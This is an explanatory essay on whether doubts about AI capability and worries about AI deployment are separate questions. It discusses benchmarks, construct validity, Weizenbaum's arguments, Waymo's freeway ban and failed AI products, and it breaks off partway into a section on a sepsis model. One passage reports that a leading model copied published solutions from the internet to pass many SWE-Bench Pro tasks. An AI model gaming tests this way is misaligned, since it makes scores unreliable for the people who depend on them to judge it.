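# Doubting what AI can do and worrying about how it is used: whether the two can be separated

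## Capability claims, doubts about them, and concerns about deployment

Some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) doubt that AI systems can do what their makers claim. Others worry about the effects of using them, including who loses work or receives a wrong diagnosis, who profits, and who answers for the mistakes. Many people make both complaints, and writers on AI disagree about whether they should. Some hold that these are separate questions and that mixing them confuses both. Others reply that the first question about using a system is whether it works, so the doubt and the worry are one complaint. Some writers also think that warnings about powerful AI help its sellers advertise it, while others fear that doubts about powerful AI will leave people unprepared for it.

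A *capability claim* is a statement that an AI system can, or soon will, do a given task to a given standard. *Capability skepticism* is doubt that such a claim is true, or that anyone has shown it to be true. Someone can think a claim is unproven without thinking it is false. A *deployment concern* is a worry about the effects of using AI, the incentives of those who build and buy it, or the rules that govern it.

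### Four kinds of capability claim

The narrowest capability claim is a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, tests programming. In each task, an AI agent, a system that can run commands and edit files by itself, receives some open-source software and a description of a change to make. Hidden tests then determine whether the change works. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran current agents on a repaired set of 642 such tasks. Anthropic's models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.4% and 99.1% of them, respectively.

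A claim about *performance on a real task* goes further, because colleagues and customers apply standards that a test script does not. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the research nonprofit METR, measured the difference for an earlier generation of models. Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a machine had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had in fact adopted. METR does not conclude that AI cannot write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest of them dated from late 2025.

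In 2026, Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% on the coding benchmark but only 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, according to the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The index consists of freelance projects, including jewellery design, floor plans and animated advertisements. As the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains, human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. Most of these projects don't involve repairing software, so the two scores are compatible, but the gap suggests that a near-perfect coding score is a poor guide to performance on paid work in general. Scores on the index have also risen quickly, from 2.5% for the best agent when it appeared in October 2025 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

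A *product promise* is what a seller tells buyers. *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (BBB National Programs, 2025) describes an advertising watchdog's review of Microsoft's claims for Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The watchdog accepted that Copilot can summarise documents and draft new ones. It did not accept the advertised productivity gain, because Microsoft's sole support was a study in which 67% to 75% of users said they were more productive, and this measured users' perceptions rather than the objective gain advertised. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but said it would comply.

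A *forecast* concerns systems that do not exist yet. In a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the researcher Ege Erdil why full automation of remote work should take another 30 years, when it had taken only two to get from ChatGPT to models that Patel thought were better programmers than he was. Two people can agree about everything those models did and still give answers decades apart. Forecasters also revise their estimates. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that AI systems able to sustain themselves without any humans are nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks they might never arrive.

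Believing a score and doubting the promise built on it is therefore no inconsistency. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the point a general form:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are two steps of inference, Warr means that the evidence is good enough for the intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the inference through both steps in order. Good evidence for each step does not amount to good evidence for the whole inference. Suppose one study finds that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text, and another finds that a law firm's memos are sound once lawyers have checked the AI's drafts. Both studies may be right, but the first supplies no premise for the second, because they measured different things and called both "legal work". Reynolds also has a real case, in which sellers of legal research tools advertised them as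 free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) based on how they had built them, and a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

### Whether a test measures what its name promises

A benchmark score can mislead in two different ways, and the simpler one is bad marking. Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that follows the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Applying that standard to SWE-Bench Pro, they repaired or discarded 480 of its 731 original tasks. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark but withdrew the recommendation after its own audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, put the share of broken tasks at about 30%. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct work failed, while others checked so little that half-finished work passed. Cheating also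 inflated scores. Dan and colleagues describe one leading model that copied the published solution from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

People had good reason to distrust SWE-Bench Pro scores in early 2026, but they couldn't know whether the scores were too high or too low. After the test was repaired and internet access was shut off, the best agents still solved nearly all the tasks, so they could do the work even though the criticism of the test was right.

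Even a perfectly marked test may not measure the ability it is named for. Researchers call this harder question *construct validity*. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing the testers care about. The paper divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, these are "multi-step mathematical reasoning", answering school word problems, and an exact match with the right answer. A claim about reasoning based on the score assumes that the metric captures success at the task and that the task captures the phenomenon, and either assumption can be wrong. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a competition that forbids calculators. The examiners picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score on those questions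 alone would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Yet *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were capabilities.

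A test that nobody has validated may still be a good test, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) seems to go too far when it says that missing evidence of validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is easier to defend. It treats construct validity as a matter of degree, with several parts: whether the tasks cover the field, whether scores agree with other measures of the same ability, and whether they predict behaviour in use. A benchmark may do well on one part and badly on another. One example is the automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the Remote Labor Index. It was usable for ranking models, since it put them in nearly the right order, but it was badly wrong about how much work they could do, crediting GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, with 17.9% of projects when human judges credited it with 6.25%.

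### Effects, incentives and governance

Concerns about deployment also differ in kind. Some are about *effects*. If a company screens job applicants with AI, the software may work badly and reject qualified people, which is *harm from failure*. It may also work well and still do damage, for example by accurately identifying applicants who are likely to join a union, which is *harm from success*. Other harms, such as the energy used in training, do not depend on how well the system performs; these are *fixed harms*. The reasons for abandoning AI projects collected in *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) include many kinds of effects, from job losses to harms that arise while people build and install a system. They also include objections to a system's purpose, as with weapons, and better engineering does not answer those objections.

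Some worries are about *incentives*. The company may want the software mainly because it is cheaper than a recruiter, and the vendor earns more by promising more. Such concerns also apply to the capability claims themselves. A review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which *EvalSafetyGap* summarises, lists misaligned incentives among nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) takes the view that "artificial intelligence" was already a marketing term when it first appeared, in a grant proposal for a summer project in 1956.

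*Governance* covers rules and responsibility, including whether a rejected applicant can appeal and to whom, who checks the software, and what power they have to stop its use. Reynolds notes a practical obstacle: developers hold some of the evidence about a system and the organisations using it hold the rest, so no single party can follow the system from its tests to its consequences. Sometimes an authority does have both the evidence and the power to act. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the department found that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had misled buyers about what its cars could do. Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences by dropping "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing.

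### Four senses of "separable"

People who ask whether doubts about capability and concerns about deployment are separable may have any of four things in mind.

Doubt about what AI can do and worry about how it is used are *logically* separable if neither entails the other. "This software picks good employees" does not entail "the company may use it", and someone who thinks the software is useless may or may not object to its use. In the debate over AI and jobs, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asks when AI will do many work tasks reliably and, separately, how strong the forces creating new jobs will be. Someone who expects capable AI soon can be cheerful or alarmed, depending on their answer to the second question. But logical separation depends on how a concern is worded, since "This software will reject good applicants by mistake" includes a claim about what the software can do.

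*Evidential* separability means that different facts settle each question. For example, in 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a description of what 2026 would look like. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Predicting the technology correctly was not enough to predict how people would use it. Still, the two bodies of evidence overlap. The 17% hallucination rate in legal research tools counts against a seller's promise and is also part of any estimate of the harm to clients.

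The questions are separable in practice if people can choose a policy without first settling what AI can do. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, presents a scenario in which AI soon transforms the world. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something very different, but the two groups set out their shared ground in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor think such agreement on policy matters more than agreement about beliefs.

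Finally, the two may be *psychologically* or *rhetorically* separable, meaning that people in fact hold them apart or argue for them separately. Often people seem not to. According to a summary of her interview with Robert Wiblin, Cotra has noticed that people who expect AI to accelerate research and invention the most tend to view its dangers very differently from those who expect little acceleration. Narayanan and Kapoor describe worldviews in which assumptions, vocabulary, readings of the evidence and perhaps values form a "tight bundle". A correlation does not show that anyone is irrational, since someone who expects faster change has more change to worry about.

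Capability doubts and deployment concerns can be separable in one of these senses but not in another. The joint statement came from people with tightly bundled worldviews who still agreed on common policies, so the two can be separable in practice even when they are not separable psychologically. Logical separation is the easiest to establish but shows the least, because two beliefs can be logically independent even when the same study bears on both and nearly everyone who holds one also holds the other.

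### The VET framework

The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026), in *VET*, proposed sorting what Americans read and hear about AI along three axes. *Valence* runs from very negative to very positive. It covers the effects people expect from AI, their attitudes to matters such as privacy and capitalism, and any good or bad motives they ascribe to AI itself. *Effectiveness* is how accurate and reliable people believe AI to be. Morris prefers to judge this against a baseline such as human experts rather than against perfection. *Trajectory* is how fast people expect the technology, its adoption or its impact to change. Morris uses the axes to identify four common narratives.

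| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Examples Morris gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | Strong | Fast | Essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei |
| Doom | Very negative | Strong | Fast | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Denial | Very negative | Weak | Slow | Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con*; the psychologist Gary Marcus |
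| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor; the roboticist Rodney Brooks |

The narratives fit statements better than they fit people. Altman and Amodei are examples of Hype, but both also appear under Doom because they signed a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Valence is also not quite the same as concern about deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor are near neutral on valence, yet they want most AI policy effort to go into the deployment stage.

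Morris's framework has three axes, but the figure plots valence against a single axis that combines effectiveness and trajectory, because those two move together in most narratives. People who think AI is powerful tend to expect it to advance and spread quickly. Morris names Normalcy as the exception. The gap between effectiveness and trajectory in Normalcy may be wider than the framework allows, since Narayanan and Kapoor say they would expect slow and gradual effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. They also tell readers not to take them for "AI skeptics".

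Morris chose the labels herself, and the people she places under Denial would contest theirs, because the word suggests that they refuse to accept an established fact. Their doubts also differ. According to Morris, Bender and Hanna reject the idea that any computer system could be intelligent, while Marcus thinks that the current technical approach will fail and that another might do better. Bender presents her own position as a demand for definitions and evidence. She writes that the term "AI" lumps together unrelated technologies, such as chess programs and translation software, and that claims about "capabilities" extrapolate from a finite set of test questions without a theory of why the system should succeed. Morris replies with evidence of usefulness, including new results in mathematics, security flaws that human experts had missed, and a score of 87.6% on an earlier coding benchmark.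 The results that Dan and colleagues published four months later strengthen her case on coding, but they concern only effectiveness. Morris also questions whether the beliefs are consistent. Many Denial narratives describe AI as ineffective and also warn that its hasty adoption will do harm, and she writes that these arguments "appear to be in conflict".

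## The view that they are separate questions

What a machine can do and what people should do with it may be separate questions, so that answering the first does not answer the second. Someone could then call AI ineffective and warn that it will do harm without the contradiction Morris suspects. The classic case for this view is *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum asked which tasks people should not give to computers even if computers can do them.

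### Weizenbaum's distinction

Weizenbaum had written one of the first chatbots, ELIZA, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s. The program looked for keywords in what a user typed and used fixed rules to turn the sentence into a reply. A user who wrote about "everybody" might get the question "Who in particular are you thinking of". A script called DOCTOR made it imitate a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words back as questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) recounts that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with a program that understood nothing.

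*Computer Power and Human Reason* argues that computers should not be given certain tasks even if they can do them. In a passage that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum says that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, if only by flipping coins in sophisticated ways, and that some of these decisions may be correct. "The point is that they ought not be given such tasks", he writes, because they would decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". According to Just Tech's summary, the book distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding is computation, which people can program, while choosing takes judgment, which draws on emotions and other things that are not mathematical.

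Weizenbaum had given another reason in 1972, also quoted by Berry: "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'". Greater accuracy would not remove this complaint, because even a defendant who got the right sentence from a machine would have nobody to argue with.

In a harsh review of the book, John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, took one of its main points to be that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum denied this in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), pointing to his statement that he saw "no way to put a bound" on how intelligent a computer might in principle become. He had also written that nobody should argue from present ignorance that computers will never do something. He claimed instead that a computer learns about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs.

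Weizenbaum's main example was psychotherapy. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and asked what harm it does in the process. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that this image of human beings would do too much harm to the wider culture.

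McCarthy's *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) rejected the comparison with lobotomy, saying that if lobotomy destroys essential parts of a personality, it doesn't cure people. McCarthy proposed a public debate on questions including whether it is immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment, assuming the usual medical tests for efficacy and side effects. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist then at MIT's AI laboratory, agreed that a large cultural gulf would separate an intelligent computer from human beings, and that a judge or psychiatrist needs to share a good deal of culture with the people they deal with. He considered the computer unsuitable for such roles for this reason, but "as a technical judgment, rather than as a moral judgment".

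McCarthy and Kuipers are right about part of the argument. If machine therapy damages how patients see themselves, researchers could look for that damage in a trial, and the moral objection would become a prediction that the treatment works badly. Weizenbaum partly encouraged this reading when he said he could not see how such a system could "cure" people in a sufficiently broad sense of the word. The complaint about responsibility is different, because a defendant could not learn whom to challenge from a test of a machine judge's accuracy. Kuipers himself insisted that a human must be responsible for whatever a machine does, at least until people understand what it would mean for a computer to be responsible.

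Weizenbaum had more trouble saying which tasks should be forbidden. McCarthy asked him to define the "obscenity" he saw in some AI research and how a graduate student could be sure of avoiding it. Weizenbaum had offered two tests, quoted in Stephen Downes's commentary on his work. He thought people should reject projects whose very contemplation ought to disgust any civilised person, such as coupling an animal's brain to a computer, and projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, such as automatic speech recognition. Downes accepts that science needs moral limits but finds this basis for them weaker. It does seem too broad, since most useful inventions have side effects that nobody can fully foresee. Weizenbaum later gave computer scientists a simpler minimum rule, recorded in Fuchs-Kittowski (2023), "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". This rule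 is easier to accept, but it leaves out the more interesting claim that some tasks proper for a person should not be given to a machine.

Weizenbaum did doubt what computers could do. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) reports that he argued that there could be no general way to make them understand natural language, because everyday talk depends so heavily on context. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject, so his doubt has failed as a guide to what programs would be able to do with language, whatever one thinks they understand. His argument about judges never depended on that doubt. A reader in 2026 can reject the doubt and still accept the argument, which is good evidence that the two were separate.

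### Four combinations of belief

People have publicly held all four combinations of views, believing or doubting AI's abilities and worrying or not worrying about its use. If belief in AI's abilities settled what to think about its use, some of these combinations would be missing.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on neural networks, has a high opinion of AI's abilities and is very worried. Morris cites interviews in which Hinton put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or even 50%. The investor Marc Andreessen also expects a great deal from AI, but in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) he worries instead that slowing it down will lead to deaths. McCarthy held a similar but milder view in 1976. He thought a computer therapist was premature, but he saw no reason why research towards one should be immoral, or why computers could never understand people.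 He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's.

The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio has a low opinion of AI's abilities but is very worried about it. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) calls the machine "hopelessly stupid" and says there is "flimsy" evidence of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly everything. He thinks the greatest risk from AI is misplaced faith in very brittle systems. The psychologist Gary Marcus is a better-known example, and Morris lists a post of his titled "Turns out Generative AI was a scam".

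Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, doubts AI's abilities and is calm about its dangers. He told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that the AI of the day was less intelligent than a cat and that talk of a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." The roboticist Rodney Brooks holds a fairly similar position. Morris writes that Brooks thinks people overrate what a technology will do in the short term and fail to anticipate how they will use it decades later.

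These labels are rough, and a "low" view of AI's abilities should specify when it was held and which systems it covers. LeCun, like Marcus, doubts the approach behind current language models but expects other designs to do better. Salvaggio's essay appeared in October 2025, before scores on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply, and its description of AI as "hopelessly stupid" is now much harder to defend. His worry still applies without that description, because people could put too much faith in a system that fails at more than half of the index's projects.

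Neither belief entails the other, because each of the four positions can be stated without contradiction. Andreessen can think that powerful AI will mostly be used well, and Salvaggio can think that people will trust weak AI with work it can't do.

Famous people who hold each combination of views don't show that the two beliefs are uncorrelated, especially if someone chose them to represent every combination. Suppose that half of 100 people think AI is very capable and half doubt it, and that 40 of the 50 believers but only 10 of the 50 doubters are worried about it. Every combination has at least ten holders, so neither view entails the other, but anyone who knew a person's view of capability could guess whether that person was worried and be right 80% of the time. Finding out how strong the association is among real people takes surveys.

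### How harm changes with accuracy

A little arithmetic shows why doubt about a system does not determine how much harm to expect from it. Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide claims. The total harm is

H = N × [e × c₁ + (1 − e) × c₂] + F

where N is the number of decisions, e the error rate, c₁ the average harm from an error, c₂ the average harm from a correct decision, and F the fixed cost, such as the energy used to train the system. A correct decision can do harm too, for example by exposing a claimant's private life to more scrutiny than before.

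Suppose, with invented numbers, that the office makes 100,000 decisions and gets 10% of them wrong. An error costs a claimant $500 on average, a correct decision costs $20, and the fixed cost is $1 million. The average harm per decision is 0.1 × $500 + 0.9 × $20 = $68, so total harm is $7.8 million including the fixed cost. If the vendor cuts the error rate to 1%, the average falls to $24.80 and the total to $3.48 million. But if the better results lead the office to extend the software to other benefits and triple the number of decisions, total harm rises to $8.44 million, more than before the error rate fell.

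| Invented case (fixed cost 1 million throughout) | Decisions | Error rate | Harm per error | Harm per correct use | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits software, first version | 100,000 | 10% | 500 | 20 | 7.80 million |
| Better version, same use | 100,000 | 1% | 500 | 20 | 3.48 million |
| Better version, three times the use | 300,000 | 1% | 500 | 20 | 8.44 million |
| Software to spot likely union members | 100,000 | 10% | 20 | 500 | 46.20 million |
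| Better version of the union software | 100,000 | 1% | 20 | 500 | 50.52 million |

The improvement to the benefits software reduces total harm as long as use stays below about 2.7 times its original level. Above that, the extra decisions cause more harm than the improvement prevents.

The last two rows hold even if use does not grow. If N stays the same, reducing e by one percentage point changes the harm by 0.01 × N × (c₂ − c₁). When errors do more harm than correct results, this change is negative, so better accuracy reduces harm. But when an employer uses the software to keep out union members, correct results do more harm than errors, so every improvement in accuracy increases the harm.

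Morris's puzzle about ineffective but harmful AI also has a simple answer here. A high error rate does great harm if N is large, and N depends on what buyers believe, the price and what managers order, as well as the product's quality. A seller's exaggerations can raise N while e stays high. If everyone knew the software was useless and nobody bought it, N would be zero and only the fixed cost would remain.

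The formula leaves out benefits and what would have happened without the software. Morris similarly argues that an AI that misdiagnoses patients may still be a great improvement if doctors misdiagnose more of them. Suppose that caseworkers would otherwise have made all 300,000 benefit decisions, with errors in 15% of them, each causing 500 of harm, and no other harm. They would have caused 22.5 million of harm, so the software's 8.44 million looks very good. If they would have made only the original 100,000 decisions, and nobody would have made the rest, they would have caused 7.5 million, and the software has made matters slightly worse. A critic and a defender of the software could therefore agree on its error rate and still disagree about whether the office should use it.

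### Waymo in November 2026

Driverless cars are a good test of the separation view because researchers have measured how well they drive. In September 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, claimed that its cars had been involved in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That is roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. The comparison covers 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). Loupia calls the results promising but thinks they need some qualification because of the method.

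The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. In a study of about 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. That is a reason to be unsure about the exact percentage, but it would take a very large error to account for the whole threefold difference.

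On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had also acted against Tesla's marketing, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which the highway patrol holds back traffic. The DMV told KQED, in *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), that the cars' "recurring incursions" into construction zones posed an imminent hazard. Waymo cars had also driven into construction zones in May, and the DMV had already imposed restrictions and required corrective action. The order stays in force until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, although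 the order covers only California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The separation view explains part of this well. A regulator can accept that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still keep the cars off the freeway. The 82% is an average over all kinds of driving, so it doesn't show how the cars behave in the rare case of a closed lane with people working in it. The people most exposed there are road workers, who never chose to ride in a Waymo. A lower crash rate also doesn't determine who should bear the remaining risk while the company works on a repair.

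But the department's complaint was about performance. It found that these cars could not be relied on to stay out of construction zones, and it will lift the order when they can. It didn't object to driverless cars as such, or to Alphabet's profits. Someone who says that the case separates capability from deployment has switched between two claims about capability. The broad one, about injuries per mile, was true, but the department issued its order because the narrow one, about closed roads, was false.

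Some other objections to robotaxis are separate from how they drive. Morris lists several things that have slowed their spread, including the worry that they take jobs from human drivers. Safer driving does not address that worry and may make it more pressing, because robotaxis threaten those jobs only if they can drive.

### Harms that need a capable system

The jobs example points to the main objection to the separation view, which is that the case for worrying about some harms rests partly on a claim about what AI can do. The two questions can still mean different things and call for different evidence, but they are not independent, because the answer to one changes the reasonable answer to the other.

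Existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, is the clearest example of a worry that depends on what AI can do. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, in Morris's summary, that superintelligent systems would develop their own goals, would be able to defeat humans in pursuing them, and would be too complex for humans to control. Anyone who rejects the claim that these systems could defeat humans has no reason, based on this argument, to fear extinction.

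Where a harm cannot happen without some capability C,

P(harm) = P(C) × P(harm | C)

The first factor is the probability that AI will have the capability, and the second is the probability of the harm if it does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two people both put the second factor at 10%, but one thinks the capability 80% likely and the other 5% likely. Their estimates of the harm are 8% and 0.5%, a sixteenfold difference that comes entirely from their views about capability. LeCun's calm about extinction therefore follows naturally from his doubts about what AI can do, and much of Hinton's alarm follows from his belief in rapid progress.

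A worry about how AI is used can also depend on doubt about what it can do. Salvaggio fears misplaced faith in brittle systems, and if the systems proved robust, that faith would no longer be misplaced. So although he and Hinton are both worried, evidence of a great advance in reliability should make Salvaggio less worried and Hinton more worried.

A defender of separation can reply that people may state such concerns as conditionals. In 1976 Weizenbaum said that if automatic speech recognition arrived, governments and other large organisations would use it to listen in on people, but he did not predict that it would arrive soon. He cited a newspaper report that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort the cables and telex messages leaving the United States, and inferred that only technical limits had kept telephone calls out of that operation. Someone who thought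 automatic speech recognition impossible could have accepted his conditional, and even supported a law against such eavesdropping just in case. Conditionals also let people with opposed forecasts support the same policies, as happened with *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*.

The reply holds for what a rule should say, but less well for how urgently it is needed. Legislators have limited time and inspectors have limited budgets. In 1976 a law against automated telephone surveillance competed for both with laws about surveillance that was already happening, and its priority depended on when, if ever, machines would be able to monitor calls. A legislator who thought such machines were fifty years away had good reason to deal with the surveillance of telex messages first.

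## The view that a system's failure to work is itself the harm

Some critics object that arguments about the proper use of AI take for granted that the systems work. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) made the best-known case for questioning that assumption, starting with people whom faulty software had hurt. Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy with two young children to support, and the state took two years to clear him. In another case, police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams after a facial recognition program matched him to the wrong person.

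One can see what went wrong for Russell and Williams without a theory of privacy or fairness. According to the *functionality critique*, whether a deployed system works is a central policy question, usually one to settle before any question about values. Raji and colleagues write that people can weigh a product's benefits against its drawbacks if it works, but that a product that doesn't work has no place on the market. On this view, doubting that a product works and worrying about its effects are the same complaint.

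Raji and colleagues also think that many scholars and policymakers make the "functionality assumption" that AI systems work. Audits of hiring software, for example, mostly check that it selects people from each protected group at no less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. They rarely check whether the people it selects are good at the job, so software that chose applicants at random would usually pass.

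### Ten kinds of failure

To show how AI fails, Raji and colleagues started from a public repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, which journalists help to compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which someone had presented the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They tagged each case with the cause of the failure, merged the tags over several meetings into ten categories in four groups, and chose well-known cases to illustrate each category. Because they selected only cases in which the technology had failed, the collection can't be used to estimate how often AI fails.

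Some tasks are *conceptually* impossible because the data have no plausible connection to what the system is supposed to predict. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics replied in an open letter that the only plausible link between a face and crime is the biased way people apply the label "criminal". Predictive policing is arguably *practically* impossible. It needs an accurate record of when and where crimes happen, and no such record exists, because victims don't report every crime and police find more crime where they patrol more.

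Engineering failures include bad design, bad implementation and missing safety features. After the BBC exposed cheating on English tests for foreign students in Britain, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office started cancelling visas, although it lacked the expertise to check the results, and experts later disagreed about whether the error rate was nearer 1% or 30%. Raji and colleagues regard this as bad design because the system put catching cheaters ahead of protecting innocent students. Their example of bad implementation is a formula that Idaho used to set assistance limits for people with developmental disabilities. Its makers built it from only a third of their records because the rest had to be thrown out for errors. Their example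 of a missing safety feature is a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm from Nest, which users could silence with a wave of the hand. The company recalled it in 2014 after finding that people could switch it off by accident.

Other failures appear only after release. Some systems lack *robustness*. When someone asked Google's search engine what to do during a seizure, a language model missed the negation in a list of things not to do and drew its answer from that list. An *adversarial attack* is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, such as fooling face detection with a 3D-printed mask. Users can also cause *unanticipated interactions* without meaning any harm. In one year, Las Vegas police used unsuitable pictures in almost half of their facial recognition searches, which made false matches much more likely.

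The last group consists of failures of communication. ScaleFactor overstated what its product could do. It raised money for AI that would supposedly do the accounts of small businesses, but former employees said dozens of human accountants did most of the work. Amazon misrepresented what its facial recognition service, Rekognition, could reliably do for the police. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California compared members of Congress with a database of mugshots at Rekognition's default setting, and the software falsely matched 28 of them, disproportionately people of colour. Amazon answered that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and at least one police client said it hadn't known about any need to change the default.

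These cases stretch the idea of a system that doesn't work. The Nest alarm could presumably detect smoke, and the Las Vegas software might have done well with better pictures. Raji and colleagues admit they have no precise definition of functionality. Judging a product by its maker's specification is too lenient if the specification is poor, but judging it by everyone's expectations would bring back the wider ethical disputes they wanted to postpone.

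### Legal remedies for a product that fails

The critique is attractive in practice because governments already know how to deal with defective products. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find", Raji and colleagues write. In the United States, consumer protection agencies can act against misleading claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall, and buyers can invoke the implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Discrimination cases also become easier, since under the law a tool that disadvantages a protected group should at least predict what its user says it predicts. Public bodies can write performance requirements into their purchasing contracts.

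Some of these remedies would have done little for Russell or Williams. Warranty law mainly gives buyers their money back, and neither man had bought the software. Product liability law does let bystanders sue, but when Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022, no case over defective software had led to a verdict under it, partly because courts weren't sure that software counts as a product.

### Sellers' figures and outside tests

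The sepsis model sold by Epic, a maker of electronic health records, is a well-measured example of a gap between a vendor's reported results and outsiders' findings. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's model, first released in 2018, gives each hospital patient a regularly updated risk score. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

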